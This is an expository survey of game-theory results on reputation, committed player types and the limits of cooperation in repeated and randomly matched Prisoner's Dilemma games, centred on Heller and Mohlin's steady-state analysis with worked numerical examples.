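Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, object that the 1982 theorem assumes a small chance of tit for tat and derives a large amount of it. They would have preferred to start from a mixture of all possible strategies and find that players end up close to tit for tat.

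A second model in the 1982 paper shows how much the result depends on the assumed type. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, so that defecting against a cooperator would earn the other less than 1. The players can then cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to do so, and there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect throughout. The player whose payoffs are known is sure to defect in the last round, and even someone who enjoys mutual cooperation gains nothing by cooperating alone, so both defect in that round and, by backward induction, in every earlier one.

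*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a theorem about this dependence. Fudenberg and Maskin start with a pair of payoffs and look for a committed type that supports it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair can be any feasible one that gives both players more than 0. The committed type follows a schedule that yields those payoffs as long as both players keep to it, and defects forever once either departs from it. However small the probability of this type, a long enough game has a sequential equilibrium with average payoffs close to the chosen pair.

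Suppose the schedule calls for mutual cooperation in a random fifth of the rounds, chosen by a signal that both players see, and for mutual defection in the rest. Each player gets 0.2 a round on average. Let each be committed with probability 1%, with g = 1 and l = 3. A normal player who breaks the schedule gets at most 2 and then nothing. A normal player who keeps to it until the partner breaks it gets 0.2 a round if the partner is committed, and otherwise loses at most 3. With n rounds left, keeping to the schedule is better if

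0.01 × 0.2n − 0.99 × 3 > 2,

which means that n is at least about 2,500. In a game of a million rounds, two normal players therefore both defect in about 80% of the rounds, even though each of them would prefer a schedule of steady cooperation. If the committed type were grim trigger instead, the same calculation would support cooperation in every round until about 500 were left. Schedules that favour one player work too, provided that the other still gets something.

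The two theorems differ in strength. Kreps and colleagues fix the committed type and describe every sequential equilibrium of the resulting game. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that for each pair of payoffs there is some type and some equilibrium, which need not be the only one. Even so, the 1982 result cannot be cited as a general case for cooperation after their theorem, because the set of equilibria depends on "the precise form of irrationality specified", and varying this form can produce all the outcomes of the infinitely repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that the approach may still be useful to someone willing to argue that some kinds of irrationality are more plausible than others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that person would have to give a reason to expect tit for tat rather than the one-in-five schedule.

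Backward induction can also fail when both players are normal but the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge, as in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. A very small departure from common knowledge allows a finite game to approximate any payoffs that the folk theorem covers, so cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes.

### One patient player

The best-known reputation theorem, from Fudenberg and Levine's *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), is about a patient player who meets a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once and has seen all earlier play. The patient player may be a type who always takes the action that a player would most like to commit to in public. If this type has any positive probability, then in every Nash equilibrium a normal patient player earns at least an amount that approaches the payoff from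 that commitment as δ approaches 1.

For example, in the version of the chain-store game in Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, an entrant decides whether to enter an incumbent's market. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 and the entrant gets 0. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives the incumbent 0 and the entrant −1, or accommodate, which gives each of them 1. In one equilibrium without committed types, every entrant enters and the incumbent always accommodates.

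Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the incumbent is committed to always fighting. Each entrant plays once and enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. If it enters and the incumbent fights, the probability that the incumbent is committed at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. Six fights raise this probability from 1% to at least 64%, after which every entrant stays out. A normal incumbent who always fights therefore gets 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in the others. This is worth at least 2δ⁶, or 1.88 at δ = 0.99, so no equilibrium can give the incumbent less, which rules out the equilibrium with constant accommodation.

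The same theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An opponent who plays once defects whatever it expects from the patient player, because defection is dominant. The patient player would therefore get −l a round from a reputation for cooperating and 0 from a reputation for defecting. Defection is the best action to commit to, but it guarantees only the 0 that any player can get without a reputation. A reputation for tit for tat is no better, since an opponent who never returns has no reason to fear retaliation. All normal players defect in every round, just as they would if nobody were committed.

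An opponent who stays for the whole game has future payoffs to lose. *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt 1993) extends the guarantee to two lasting players when the best commitment holds the opponent to the lowest payoff they can be forced to accept. The player with the reputation must also be much more patient than the opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent defection holds the opponent to this minimum, which is 0, but it also earns the committed player only 0, so the guarantee is again no help.

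Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, get a strong result for this game, though it is not mutual cooperation. They note that against an opponent who cares about the future, tit for tat is a better commitment than defection, and other strategies that reward and punish can be better still. In their model, the patient player may be committed to any pure strategy that depends on a bounded number of recent rounds, and each intended action has a small chance ε of coming out as the opposite.

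In their example, g = l = 1. If the opponent is patient and the player with the reputation is even more patient, that player gets close to 3/2 − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium. One way to reach this payoff is for the opponent to always cooperate while the more patient player alternates between cooperation and defection. With a 5% mistake rate (ε = 0.05), the more patient player averages 1.4 a round and the opponent 0.05, the same as the opponent would get from permanent mutual defection. Commitment greatly narrows the possible outcomes here, but the more patient player takes nearly all the gains.

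The proof needs the mistakes because a player cannot easily show how it would punish a defection that never happens. Celentani and colleagues describe an example by Schmidt with a "perverse" type, who differs from the useful committed type only in how it reacts to deviations. Fear of this type can stop an opponent from playing the best response to the useful one. If every action sometimes goes wrong, the opponent learns the reactions by seeing them. As mistakes become rarer, this learning takes longer, and the player building the reputation needs a discount factor even closer to 1.

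### Two equally patient players

When both players are equally patient, reputations are harder to build. Cripps and Thomas showed this in 1997 for a game with no conflict of interest. Row chooses U or D, and Column simultaneously chooses L or R. Each gets 1 if they choose U and L, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there is a small chance that Row always plays U. Some equilibria still leave both players with payoffs close to 0, even though one would expect Column to play L soon.

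In these equilibria Column plays R for a long time, while a normal Row plays U with high probability and D with low probability. If Column tries L in a round where Row plays D, Row has shown that it is normal, and both players get 0 forever after. For a patient Column, even a slight risk of this outweighs a gain of 1 in a single round. In the last round before Column would switch to L for good, a risk of 1 − δ is enough, which is 1% at δ = 0.99. A normal Row therefore plays U so often that Column learns very little from seeing it. As the players become more patient, the reputation takes more rounds to form, and the delay cancels what Row would gain from it.

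According to Cripps and colleagues, Chan showed that when players are equally patient and there is a small chance that one of them always takes a given action, a folk theorem still holds except in two kinds of game. These are games where the committed action is dominant and games of strictly conflicting interests. In the latter, the opponent's best reply to the commitment gives the opponent exactly its minimum payoff and gives the committed player the highest payoff possible when the opponent gets at least that minimum.

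The chain-store game has strictly conflicting interests, and Cripps and colleagues prove that reputation works there for equally patient players. A later reward could persuade the entrant to put up with being fought, but none is available when the incumbent's future payoff is close to 2, because the entrant's is then close to 0. The entrant will therefore enter only if there is a substantial chance that the incumbent accommodates right away, and this chance does not shrink as δ rises. Each fight is thus informative about the incumbent's type, so the number of fights stays limited. The incumbent's payoff approaches 2 in every Nash equilibrium, provided that only the incumbent may be committed and other strange types are very unlikely.

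The Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet their condition. With g = 1 and l = 3, the highest payoff in the folk theorem's region is 1.25, but a player who commits to defection earns 0 and one who commits to cooperation earns −3, because the other player defects in reply to both. Defection falls under Chan's exception for dominant actions, but the reputation result for that exception guarantees only 0, the payoff from permanent defection. A small chance that Row always cooperates does not force cooperation. If both normal players always defect, neither can gain by changing, since Column would defect against a committed cooperator anyway.

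Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, obtain much broader results by having the players move in turn within each round. In the game with U and L, suppose Row moves second and sees Column choose L. Playing U then earns Row 1 immediately and strengthens its reputation, while playing D earns 0 and destroys it. Row can no longer threaten to punish L, so the equilibria with long delays disappear. Under their conditions, a player who may be committed to the best repeated-game strategy gets the highest payoff that still leaves the opponent its minimum. If both players may be committed, play comes to resemble a war of attrition, in which each holds out until one gives in, and the equilibrium payoffs converge to a single pair.

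Their conditions exclude the Prisoner's Dilemma even with sequential moves. A game qualifies if the opponent gets more than its minimum when the player with the reputation gets the highest possible payoff, or if the game has strictly conflicting interests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest possible payoff is 1 + g/(1 + l), and the other player then gets 0, which is its minimum, so the first condition fails. The second fails because no single pair of actions produces these payoffs.

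The 1982 argument cannot fill the gap either, because it depends on both players defecting to the end once Row turns out to be normal. In an infinitely repeated game, two patient players who know that they are both normal still have all the equilibria of the folk theorem, including cooperative ones. A normal Row may then have little to lose by revealing that it is normal. Watson (1994), in *Cooperation in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Perturbations*, studies this infinitely repeated game with perturbations of the kind that Kreps and colleagues introduced.

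### Many possible commitments

Aumann and Sorin try to avoid assuming a committed type chosen to produce cooperation. Their theorem covers games with common interests, where one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. In one of their examples, both players get 2 if they coordinate on one pair of actions, 1 if they coordinate on another, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. Repetition alone does not guarantee the better outcome, because getting 1 in every round is still an equilibrium.

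Each player assigns a small probability to the other being an automaton, whose action depends on at most a fixed number of the opponent's latest moves. The possible types of automaton must include every strategy that always takes the same action. If the game is long enough or the players are patient enough, this perturbed game has pure-strategy equilibria, and all of them give both players close to the best payoff of 2.

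The proof draws on the 1982 argument. If an equilibrium gave the players much less than 2, one of them could deviate and always take the better action. The other would conclude that it faced an automaton, experiment to find out which one, and discover that the best reply is the matching action. Both would then get 2, so the deviating player would gain, and the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

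This explains why the automata must have short memories. Without this limit, an automaton could punish a single experiment for ever, and a normal player who feared this would not experiment. Limiting the automaton's complexity is not enough, although Aumann and Sorin at first conjectured that it would be, because even a simple automaton can punish for ever. The restriction to pure equilibria also matters, because mixed equilibria can have poor outcomes even in a game where one pair of actions gives both players 1 and every other pair gives both 0.

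The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a game of common interests, because a player who defects alone does better than under mutual cooperation. Aumann and Sorin regard the common-interests condition as indispensable. When players disagree about which efficient outcome is best, there are in general no pure equilibria.

Aumann and Kurz worked out a uniqueness result for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1978, with help from Jonathan Cave. In their infinitely repeated game, each player could remember only the other's last move, which leaves eight deterministic strategies. Repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies left only tit for tat for both players. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium among these eight strategies, so the result depends on the elimination procedure as well as on the limited memory. The eight don't include grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, because both require players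 to remember their own last move.

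## Changing partners: how committed players undo earlier explanations of cooperation

When partners change every round, strangers have to do the punishing. Economists have proposed several ways to organise this, most of which assume that every player is normal. Heller and Mohlin argue that even a small share of committed players would undo these schemes.

### Contagion

Kandori in 1992 and Ellison in 1994 showed that a large but finite population can cooperate even if players know nothing about their partners. Everyone starts by cooperating, and a player who meets a defector defects against everyone from then on. One defector therefore creates a second, those two create two more, and so on until the whole population defects.

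Defection spreads quickly. If one player in a population of 1,000 starts defecting, about 640 players defect after ten rounds and about 980 after twelve. With g = 1, the first defector gets 2 from each partner who still cooperates, for a total of about 19 however long the game lasts. Cooperating forever yields a total of 100 at δ = 0.99. So no player wants to defect first, even though the others couldn't identify who did.

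Ellison pointed out that if a single "crazy" player always defects, contagion starts in the first round and cooperation ends after about a dozen rounds. Normal players who expect this have no reason to cooperate even at the beginning. With g = 1, l = 3 and one crazy player among 1,000, a normal player who follows the contagion strategy earns less than 8 in total on average, while one who defects from the start earns about 17. A normal player who also defects from the start brings the collapse forward by only about one round, so the threat of contagion no longer deters anyone.

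The crazy player does not have to defect all the time. Heller and Mohlin explain that if someone defects with positive probability in every round, normal players will think contagion has probably begun, even after a long period in which no partner has defected against them. Ellison himself thought the assumption that all players in a large population are rational and know each other's strategies might be both "very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible" (quoted in Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020, *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*).

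### Good and bad labels

Contagion punishes everyone because players cannot tell who defected. Sugden in 1986 and Kandori in 1992 studied populations in which each player has a label that partners can see. Everyone starts with a good label and loses it by defecting against a partner whose label is good. Normal players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. A player who always defects soon has a bad label, and the others can keep cooperating with each other. They are willing to punish because defecting against a bad partner gains l and leaves their own label unchanged.

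The labels are hard to work out. Whether Bob deserves a bad label for defecting depends on the label of the partner he defected against, which depends on how that partner treated earlier partners, and so on. In Heller and Mohlin's model, players see only a few of their partner's past actions.

Suppose that 1% of the population always defects and everyone else somehow follows the label rule correctly. Normal players then defect in about 1% of their rounds, always as a punishment. A recorded defection picked at random is therefore about as likely to be a punishment by a normal player as a defection by a committed one. The same is true for any other small committed share, such as 0.1%. Players who treat every defection as proof of a bad label will therefore also punish normal players for having punished someone else. If all normal players react this way and each sees one past action by their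 partner, the only steady state is for everybody to defect.

Records of actions also penalize players for punishing, because later partners cannot tell punishment from cheating. In the offensive example, with g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, players will cooperate with a partner who is sure to cooperate only if an extra defection on their record lowers their later payoff by at least 2.3. They will punish a partner who is sure to defect only if it lowers their later payoff by at most 1.7. No reduction satisfies both conditions. In the defensive example, with g = 1 and l = 3, any reduction between 1 and 3 satisfies both, and Heller and Mohlin's own cooperative pattern relies on this range.

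Heller and Mohlin argue that records of actions are not enough for players to reconstruct the labels. If they were, players could sustain full cooperation in offensive games, which is impossible once a few players are committed.

### Belief-free equilibria

A player who is indifferent between cooperating and defecting is willing to do either, and so is willing to punish. Takahashi used this idea in 2010 to construct belief-free equilibria, in which players are always indifferent between the two actions but choose them with probabilities that depend on their partner's record. Heller and Mohlin note that without committed players, such equilibria can support full cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma, and that many different strategies can achieve this.

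In the offensive example, suppose players are very patient and see one randomly chosen past action of their partner. They cooperate if that action was cooperation, and defect with probability r if it was defection. An extra defection on a player's record then lowers their later payoff by 2.7r on average, because with probability r it leads a later partner to defect, which gives the player −1.7 instead of 1. At r = 2.3/2.7, or about 85%, this loss exactly offsets the gain of 2.3 from defecting against a cooperator. Since all players follow the same rule, a partner's past defection doesn't help predict what the partner will do next. A player who saw one would therefore still be indifferent, and so willing to defect 85% of the time.

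Now suppose 1% of the players are committed to cooperating at random half of the time, whatever they see. If normal players keep to the same rule, a partner whose record shows a defection has about a 16% chance of being committed, and a partner whose record shows cooperation has about a 0.5% chance. The first partner will defect about 10% of the time and the second about 2.6% of the time. The gain from defecting is 2.3 − 0.6p when the partner defects with probability p, so it is about 2.24 against the first partner and 2.28 against the second.

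Defecting reduces a player's later payoff by the same amount in both cases, because future partners will see the action but not whom it was aimed at. Players therefore cannot be indifferent between cooperating and defecting after both records. If they are indifferent when the partner has a bad record, they strictly prefer to defect against one with a good record. If they are indifferent when the partner has a good record, they strictly prefer to cooperate with one who has a bad record, so nobody punishes. Even a difference as small as that between 2.24 and 2.28 is enough to decide the choice of a player who would otherwise be indifferent.

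The same comparison underlies Heller and Mohlin's impossibility result for offensive games. In these games, normal players have the strongest reason to defect against those who look most cooperative. They therefore treat habitual defectors more leniently, and a player who always defects does better than one who sometimes cooperates. An exception occurs when committed and normal players defect equally often, because records are then uninformative. Heller and Mohlin use this case to construct an equilibrium with some cooperation in an offensive game, but they exclude it by requiring committed players' behaviour to vary enough that the two defection rates cannot be equal.

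Heller's *Instability of Belief-Free Equilibria* (2017) examines how fragile such equilibria are in games between fixed players. For example, if a player uses generous tit for tat with g = l = 1, δ = 0.9 and a probability q = 4/9 of cooperating after a defection, each defection against that player gains 1 now and loses exactly 1 in the next round, so every strategy earns the same. But if there is a small chance that the player is instead committed to cooperating at random half of the time, always defecting becomes strictly the best reply, because defecting against this type gains 1 and loses nothing. Lowering q a little does not solve the problem, because the partner's estimate of the chance of commitment changes during the game, and no single q keeps the partner indifferent throughout.

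### The exception when g equals l

If g = l, a player gains the same amount from defecting whatever the partner does, so a partner's record may be informative without changing the player's incentives. Heller and Mohlin describe this game as one in which each player can give up g to provide the partner with 1 + g. Normal players can make up for the committed players' failure to punish by punishing slightly more often themselves. With changing partners, the chance of meeting a committed player stays the same from round to round, so one adjustment is enough.

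Dilmé constructed a contagious equilibrium for this case in 2016. It resembles tit for tat and still holds when some players are committed. Heller and Mohlin know of no other earlier paper that adds rare committed types to a repeated game with random matching.

However, the construction works only if g and l are exactly equal. Equality also allows many other cooperative strategies, so Heller and Mohlin's uniqueness result does not hold in that case. None of these strategies is evolutionarily stable, and requiring evolutionary stability leaves defection as the only outcome.

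### Anonymous populations

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, in large anonymous populations, no other strategy can succeed where these fail. They call a game anonymous if a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and on how many of the others take each action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with random matching is anonymous if players must choose before they learn anything about their current partner. It remains anonymous even if they learn after each round what every player in the population did.

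In the main model, each player is either normal or committed to always defecting. Let qₙ be the probability, from a normal player's point of view, that n of the other N − 1 players are committed. If this player also started to defect all the time, the population would contain n + 1 permanent defectors instead of n. How easily the others could notice depends on

Δ = max |Σ (qₙ − qₙ₋₁)|,

where the sum runs over some set of values of n, and the maximum is over all such sets. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the distribution of committed players smooth if Δ goes to zero as the population grows. For single-peaked distributions such as the binomial, Δ is simply the probability of the most likely number of committed players.

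If each player is independently committed with probability 1%, Δ is about 0.13 in a population of 1,000, 0.04 in a population of 10,000 and 0.004 in a population of a million. The expected number of committed players matters more than their share. In any large population, Δ is about 0.04 when 100 committed players are expected and about 0.37 when one is. The condition fails if players know too much about the number of committed players. If everyone knew that it was even, an extra defector would always make it odd, and Δ would be 1. Δ would also be 1 if everyone knew that exactly ten players were committed, because an eleventh permanent defector would be noticed.

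The other condition is that the committed action is pairwise dominant: whenever one player takes it and another does not, the first earns more than the second by at least a fixed amount c, whatever everyone else does. Pairwise dominance compares the payoffs of different players at the same time, whereas ordinary dominance compares the payoffs one player would get from different actions. Defection is pairwise dominant in the anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma because defectors and cooperators have nearly the same chance of meeting a cooperative partner. If payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, c is close to min(g, l)/(1 + g + l).

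The proof compares normal players with committed ones. A normal player who switches to permanent defection when n others are committed gets what a committed player would get if there were n + 1. Since Δ is small, this is on average within Δ of what committed players already earn in equilibrium. The switch must not pay, so committed players can earn at most Δ more than normal ones. But they do earn more whenever normal players cooperate, by at least c times the frequency of cooperation. Normal players can therefore cooperate in at most a fraction

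Δ(1 + c)/c

of the rounds, with later rounds discounted as usual. The extra Δ in this expression covers the possibility that nobody is committed, in which case there are no committed players for the comparison.

With g = 1 and l = 3, c is about 0.2 and the limit is about 6Δ. If 1% of players are committed, normal players can cooperate in at most 76% of rounds in a population of 1,000, 24% in one of 10,000 and 2.4% in one of a million. In the offensive example, the limit for a million players is about 1.6%. The theorem holds whether the game is offensive or defensive, and whether or not g equals l. The players' patience doesn't affect the limit, since δ does not appear in it.

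The reputation theorems for fixed players also consider a normal player who imitates a committed one. In those theorems, imitation benefits the player because the opponent eventually notices and responds, whereas when partners change it does so because the others can hardly detect it.

Cooperation still fails under small departures from the model. It fails even if some pairs meet more often than others, as long as the square of the ratio between the highest and lowest meeting probabilities is below 1 + g. With g = 1, some pairs can meet about 1.4 times as often as others. The result also holds with other committed types present, except that those committed to cooperating continue to do so.

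### Players who can identify one another

If players can see who their partner is, each pair can run its own grim trigger. A committed defector then prevents cooperation only in its own pairs, so normal players can cooperate with each other however many committed players there are. But with 1,000 players and g = 1, separate grim triggers need a δ of 0.999, while contagion deters a first defection at about 0.93 if everybody is normal. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that separate grim triggers require 1 − δ to be small relative to 1/N, whereas contagion only requires it to be small relative to 1/log N.

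Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, show that cooperation can still fail when players can identify one another. Their result requires the committed action to be population dominant, meaning that anyone who takes it earns more than the population average, by at least a fixed amount c times the share of players who do something else. If the number of committed players is again smooth, nearly everyone takes the population dominant action, whatever δ is and however well players observe each other.

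Defecting against everyone is not population dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma with identified partners. The other players can cooperate among themselves and defect against the player who always defects. That player then gets 0, while the others get close to 1.

In a public-goods game, it is harder to exclude anyone from the benefits. Suppose each of 1,000 players can work at a cost of 1 to give the others a total benefit of 3, split equally. Players can also send money to anyone they choose, with 1% lost in transit. If everyone but one works, the shirker gets 3 and the workers get about 2 each. The workers can reward one another, but transfers cannot raise their average above 2. Shirking and sending no money is therefore population dominant, and almost nobody works in a large population that is likely to contain some players committed to that strategy. Rewarding contributors doesn't prevent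 this, because rewards are also voluntary contributions that selfish players can withhold.

Compulsory fines make contributions possible because they can push a shirker's payoff below the average. A wealthy outsider who pays only those who work can also make contributions possible, if everyone knows that the outsider is normal. But if there are many paymasters and each may be committed to paying nothing, then in a large population nearly all the paymasters stop paying and the workers stop working.

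Cooperation can also become harder to sustain when it benefits bystanders more. Suppose that helping a partner costs the helper C, gives the partner B, and gives every other player X. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that refusing to help anyone is population dominant exactly when X > (B − C)/2. With B = 3 and C = 1, cooperation fails in large populations if X is greater than 1, because a player whom nobody helps still benefits from the help that others give each other. Below that threshold, sufficiently patient normal players can cooperate if they see all past actions.

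Normal players reveal themselves in the first round by doing something a committed player would never do, and afterwards they know whom to cooperate with. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that belief-free equilibria would usually not work here. These equilibria require a player to be indifferent between actions whatever the others' types are, but a player who is certain that all the others are committed must choose the action with the highest payoff in the current round.

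### Why records are a separate case

In Heller and Mohlin's model, players see part of a partner's record before they choose, so the theorem about anonymous populations does not apply. If players see at least two of a partner's past actions, and normal players defect against anyone they see has defected two or more times, a player who always defects gets 0. Normal players who cooperate with each other get nearly 1, so defection is not pairwise dominant.

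The two models also treat the number of committed players differently. Heller and Mohlin let the committed share of an infinite population shrink to zero, while Sugaya and Wolitzky let a finite population grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result requires enough uncertainty about the number of committed defectors that one more would be hard to detect. It therefore does not rule out cooperation in a population with records, where players can direct punishment at a defector.

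## The one cooperative pattern that remains when strategies are stationary

Once some players are committed, strangers can sustain cooperation only if they know something about each other and have an incentive to punish a partner with a bad record. In Heller and Mohlin's model, players get this information from their partners' records, but in offensive games they have no incentive to punish.

### A population with no first round

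The population is infinite, and the k actions that a player sees are a random sample of everything the partner has done to other players. The player learns how many of the k were defections, but not when they happened or what the partner's opponents did. A stationary strategy gives a probability of defecting for each possible count from 0 to k. Players don't discount the future, so they care only about their long-run average payoff.

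The model has no first round. Heller and Mohlin argue that people have traded since time immemorial, and that nobody bases today's decisions on what happened in the first trade. They therefore study steady states, each consisting of a mix of strategies and a distribution of records that stays the same as people play those strategies.

The strategies alone don't determine how people behave. Suppose k = 3 and all players choose whichever action they see more often in the partner's sample. If everyone has always cooperated, they will continue to cooperate. They will also continue to behave as they have if everyone has always defected, or if everyone has defected half of the time. In an ordinary repeated game, the first round would determine which of these happens, but here the description of a steady state has to include how people behave as well as their strategies.

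A steady state is a Nash equilibrium if no normal player can earn more by switching strategies, once the player's record reflects the switch. Someone who changes to permanent defection, for example, gets the payoff of a player whose every sampled action is a defection. The gains made while the old record still looked good are negligible in an infinitely long average.

A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria as the share ε of committed players shrinks to zero. The model requires at least one committed strategy that may take either action after any observation, because otherwise some records would never appear.

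If everyone were normal and cooperated, all records would be clean. Players could then plan to defect against anyone with a single observed defection, and nobody would have to carry out the threat. With k = 2, this is a Nash equilibrium in both the offensive and the defensive examples, even though punishing might not be in a player's interest. When every record turns up, however, players' response to each one must serve their own interest. Reinhard Selten's 1975 concept of perfect equilibrium similarly gives every action a small chance of occurring by mistake.

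Committed players who always defect would not be enough. With k = 2, their samples would always contain two defections. A sample with exactly one would almost certainly belong to a normal player who had punished somebody, so it would not help predict what the partner will do next.

### Offensive games: only defection survives

Heller and Mohlin's first theorem is that in an offensive game, under a mild condition on the committed players, the only perfect equilibrium is for all normal players to defect all the time. This holds for every k, so seeing a thousand past actions instead of two would not help.

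The offensive example with g = 2.3 and l = 1.7 shows why. Suppose a player meets two kinds of partner equally often, and their records suggest a 10% chance of defection for one kind and a 50% chance for the other. Defecting gains 2.24 against the first kind and 2 against the second. A player who cooperates with the first kind and defects against the second could instead defect against the first and cooperate with the second, gaining 0.24 from each such swap. The player's own record would contain just as many defections, so future partners would treat the player the same way.

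Normal players therefore defect against the partners most likely to cooperate. If they cooperate at all, they do so with those most likely to defect. Heller and Mohlin call such strategies "defector-favoring".

If one normal strategy defected more often than another, it would earn more. Defection earns a higher payoff in every round, whatever the partner does, and normal partners are no harsher towards the more frequent defector. Committed partners might be, but their effect disappears as their share shrinks. Since all normal strategies earn the same in equilibrium, all normal players must defect equally often.

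Any information in a record must therefore come from differences between committed and normal players. Because strategies are stationary, a partner's sampled actions come from the same behaviour the partner is about to show. A sample of only defections thus suggests that the partner is especially likely to defect now, and normal players are most lenient towards such a partner. A player who always defects shows everyone this sample, and so gets the most lenient treatment while taking the more profitable action in every round. This earns more than sometimes cooperating, so normal players never cooperate.

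Heller and Mohlin require the committed players to satisfy a condition they call regularity, which keeps records informative by ensuring that committed and normal players cannot all defect at the same rate. A single committed strategy that defects half of the time regardless of what it sees fails this condition, because normal players might also defect half of the time. The condition holds if there are two committed strategies that defect at different fixed rates.

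Heller and Mohlin's partly cooperative equilibrium, which regularity excludes, has k = 1. Every player, normal or committed, defects with probability 10% after seeing a cooperation and 81.7% after seeing a defection. As a result, each player defects in 35.3% of rounds and earns about 0.78 a round. A player who always defected would earn about 0.60, and no other rate of defection would earn more than 35.3% does.

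This equilibrium breaks down if some committed players defect at a different rate. A partner who has defected is then slightly more likely to defect again, and the normal players direct most of their defections at the wrong partners. Someone who defects in 35.3% of rounds without looking at the record would have the same reputation as everyone else and a higher payoff.

### Defensive games: cooperate after none, defect after two

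In defensive games, players gain more by defecting against those who are likely to defect, so self-interest and punishment point in the same direction. The second theorem covers these games when players see at least two actions. It says that cooperation is a perfect equilibrium outcome, and that in every equilibrium with full cooperation, normal players

- cooperate if they see no defections,
- defect if they see two or more, and
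- defect with an average probability q, strictly between 0 and 1, if they see exactly one.

Full cooperation requires normal players to cooperate after seeing a clean sample, because nearly all samples are clean when nearly everyone cooperates.

Normal players must sometimes defect after seeing a single defection. If they never did, a player could gain about ga by defecting against a small share a of partners with clean samples, while the chance that a later partner sees two defections would be much smaller, of the order of a². For example, let g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, and suppose that others defect only after they see two defections. A player who defects 10% of the time gains 0.1 a round. A later partner sees two defections with a probability of 1%, which lowers the player's payoff by about 0.04. The player therefore earns about 1.06 a round, while those who always cooperate earn 1.

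Some normal players defect after seeing one defection, so defecting must be at least as good as cooperating at that point. A partner with two or more observed defections is more likely to defect now than a partner with one, and in a defensive game this raises the immediate gain from defecting. The later loss from defecting is the same in both cases, so defecting is strictly better after two or more defections.

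Suppose instead that normal players always defected after seeing one defection. If they defect in a small share x of rounds, a sample of k actions contains a defection with a probability of about kx, so they would have to defect in at least that share of rounds. With k = 2, a defection rate of 1% would lead to 2%, then 4%, and so on. So no steady state can have a defection rate that is positive but close to zero, and committed players keep the rate above zero.

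After one observed defection, therefore, either some normal players must defect and others cooperate, or each must randomise. Both actions must then give the same payoff, which determines q. Let μ be the probability that a partner with one observed defection will defect now. The immediate gain from defecting is (1 − μ)g + μl.

The later loss depends on how many people react. Each defection turns up in the samples of k later partners on average. A share q of them defect in response, and each of these costs the player l + 1, because the player gets −l instead of 1. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

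q = [(1 − μ)g + μl] / [k(l + 1)].

The probability μ depends on q. If normal players punish more often, more of the samples with one defection belong to normal players who have punished someone, so μ falls and the gain from defecting falls with it. The later loss rises with q. The gain and the loss are therefore equal at exactly one value of q for any given behaviour of the committed players.

The formula puts q between g/[k(l + 1)] and l/[k(l + 1)]. On average, each defection by a normal player provokes kq further defections. Because kq is always less than one, a chain of punishments dies out. The population can therefore punish defection without the collapse that would follow if everyone defected after seeing one defection. If players see more of each other's past, q falls in proportion, because more players then observe each defection.

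Heller and Mohlin describe their pattern as a new variant of image scoring, a rule that Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1998. Under image scoring, players defect if the partner's last k actions include at least a certain number of defections. The new pattern combines two such rules, with thresholds of one and two defections. The combination matters because neither rule supports full cooperation if all normal players use it. It is also consistent with Rosenthal's 1979 study of steady states in which players see only the partner's last action and all use the same rule without randomising. He found that, apart from a few borderline cases, only defection survives.

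### The example with q = 1/6

Heller and Mohlin illustrate the theorem with g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2. The committed players choose each action half the time, whatever they see. One sixth of the normal players defect after seeing at least one defection, and the other five sixths defect only after seeing two.

First, consider how often normal players defect. A committed player's sample contains two defections with probability 1/4 and exactly one with probability 1/2. Normal players meet committed ones in a share ε of rounds and defect against them with an average probability of 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3. They also punish each other. If normal players defect in a share x of rounds, a normal partner's sample contains one defection with a probability of about 2x, and one sixth of those who see it defect. Therefore

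x = ε/3 + x/3,

which gives x = ε/2. Terms in ε² are small enough to ignore.

A player sees exactly one defection in about 1.5ε of all rounds. Normal partners account for ε of this and committed partners for 0.5ε, so a partner with one observed defection is committed with probability 1/3 and will defect with probability 1/6. The immediate gain from defecting in all these rounds is

1.5ε × (5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 3) = 2ε.

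The later loss is 1.5ε × 2q × 4 = 12qε. The two are equal when q = 1/6, the value assumed at the start.

The same calculation for a single encounter shows why players respond differently to each sample:

| Defections seen | Share of rounds | Chance that the partner is committed | Chance that the partner defects | Gain from defecting now | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 1.75ε | about 0 | about 0 | 1 | 4/3 |
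| 1 | 1.5ε | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 0.25ε | about 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4/3 |

The later loss is the same in every row, but the gain rises with the number of defections seen. In an offensive game, the gain would fall as that number rises, so players would want to defect against clean records first.

The pattern deters both occasional and habitual defectors. A player who defects against 10% of partners with clean samples now earns about 0.95, down from 1.06 when nobody punished a single defection. A player who always defects earns 0, because every normal partner sees two defections.

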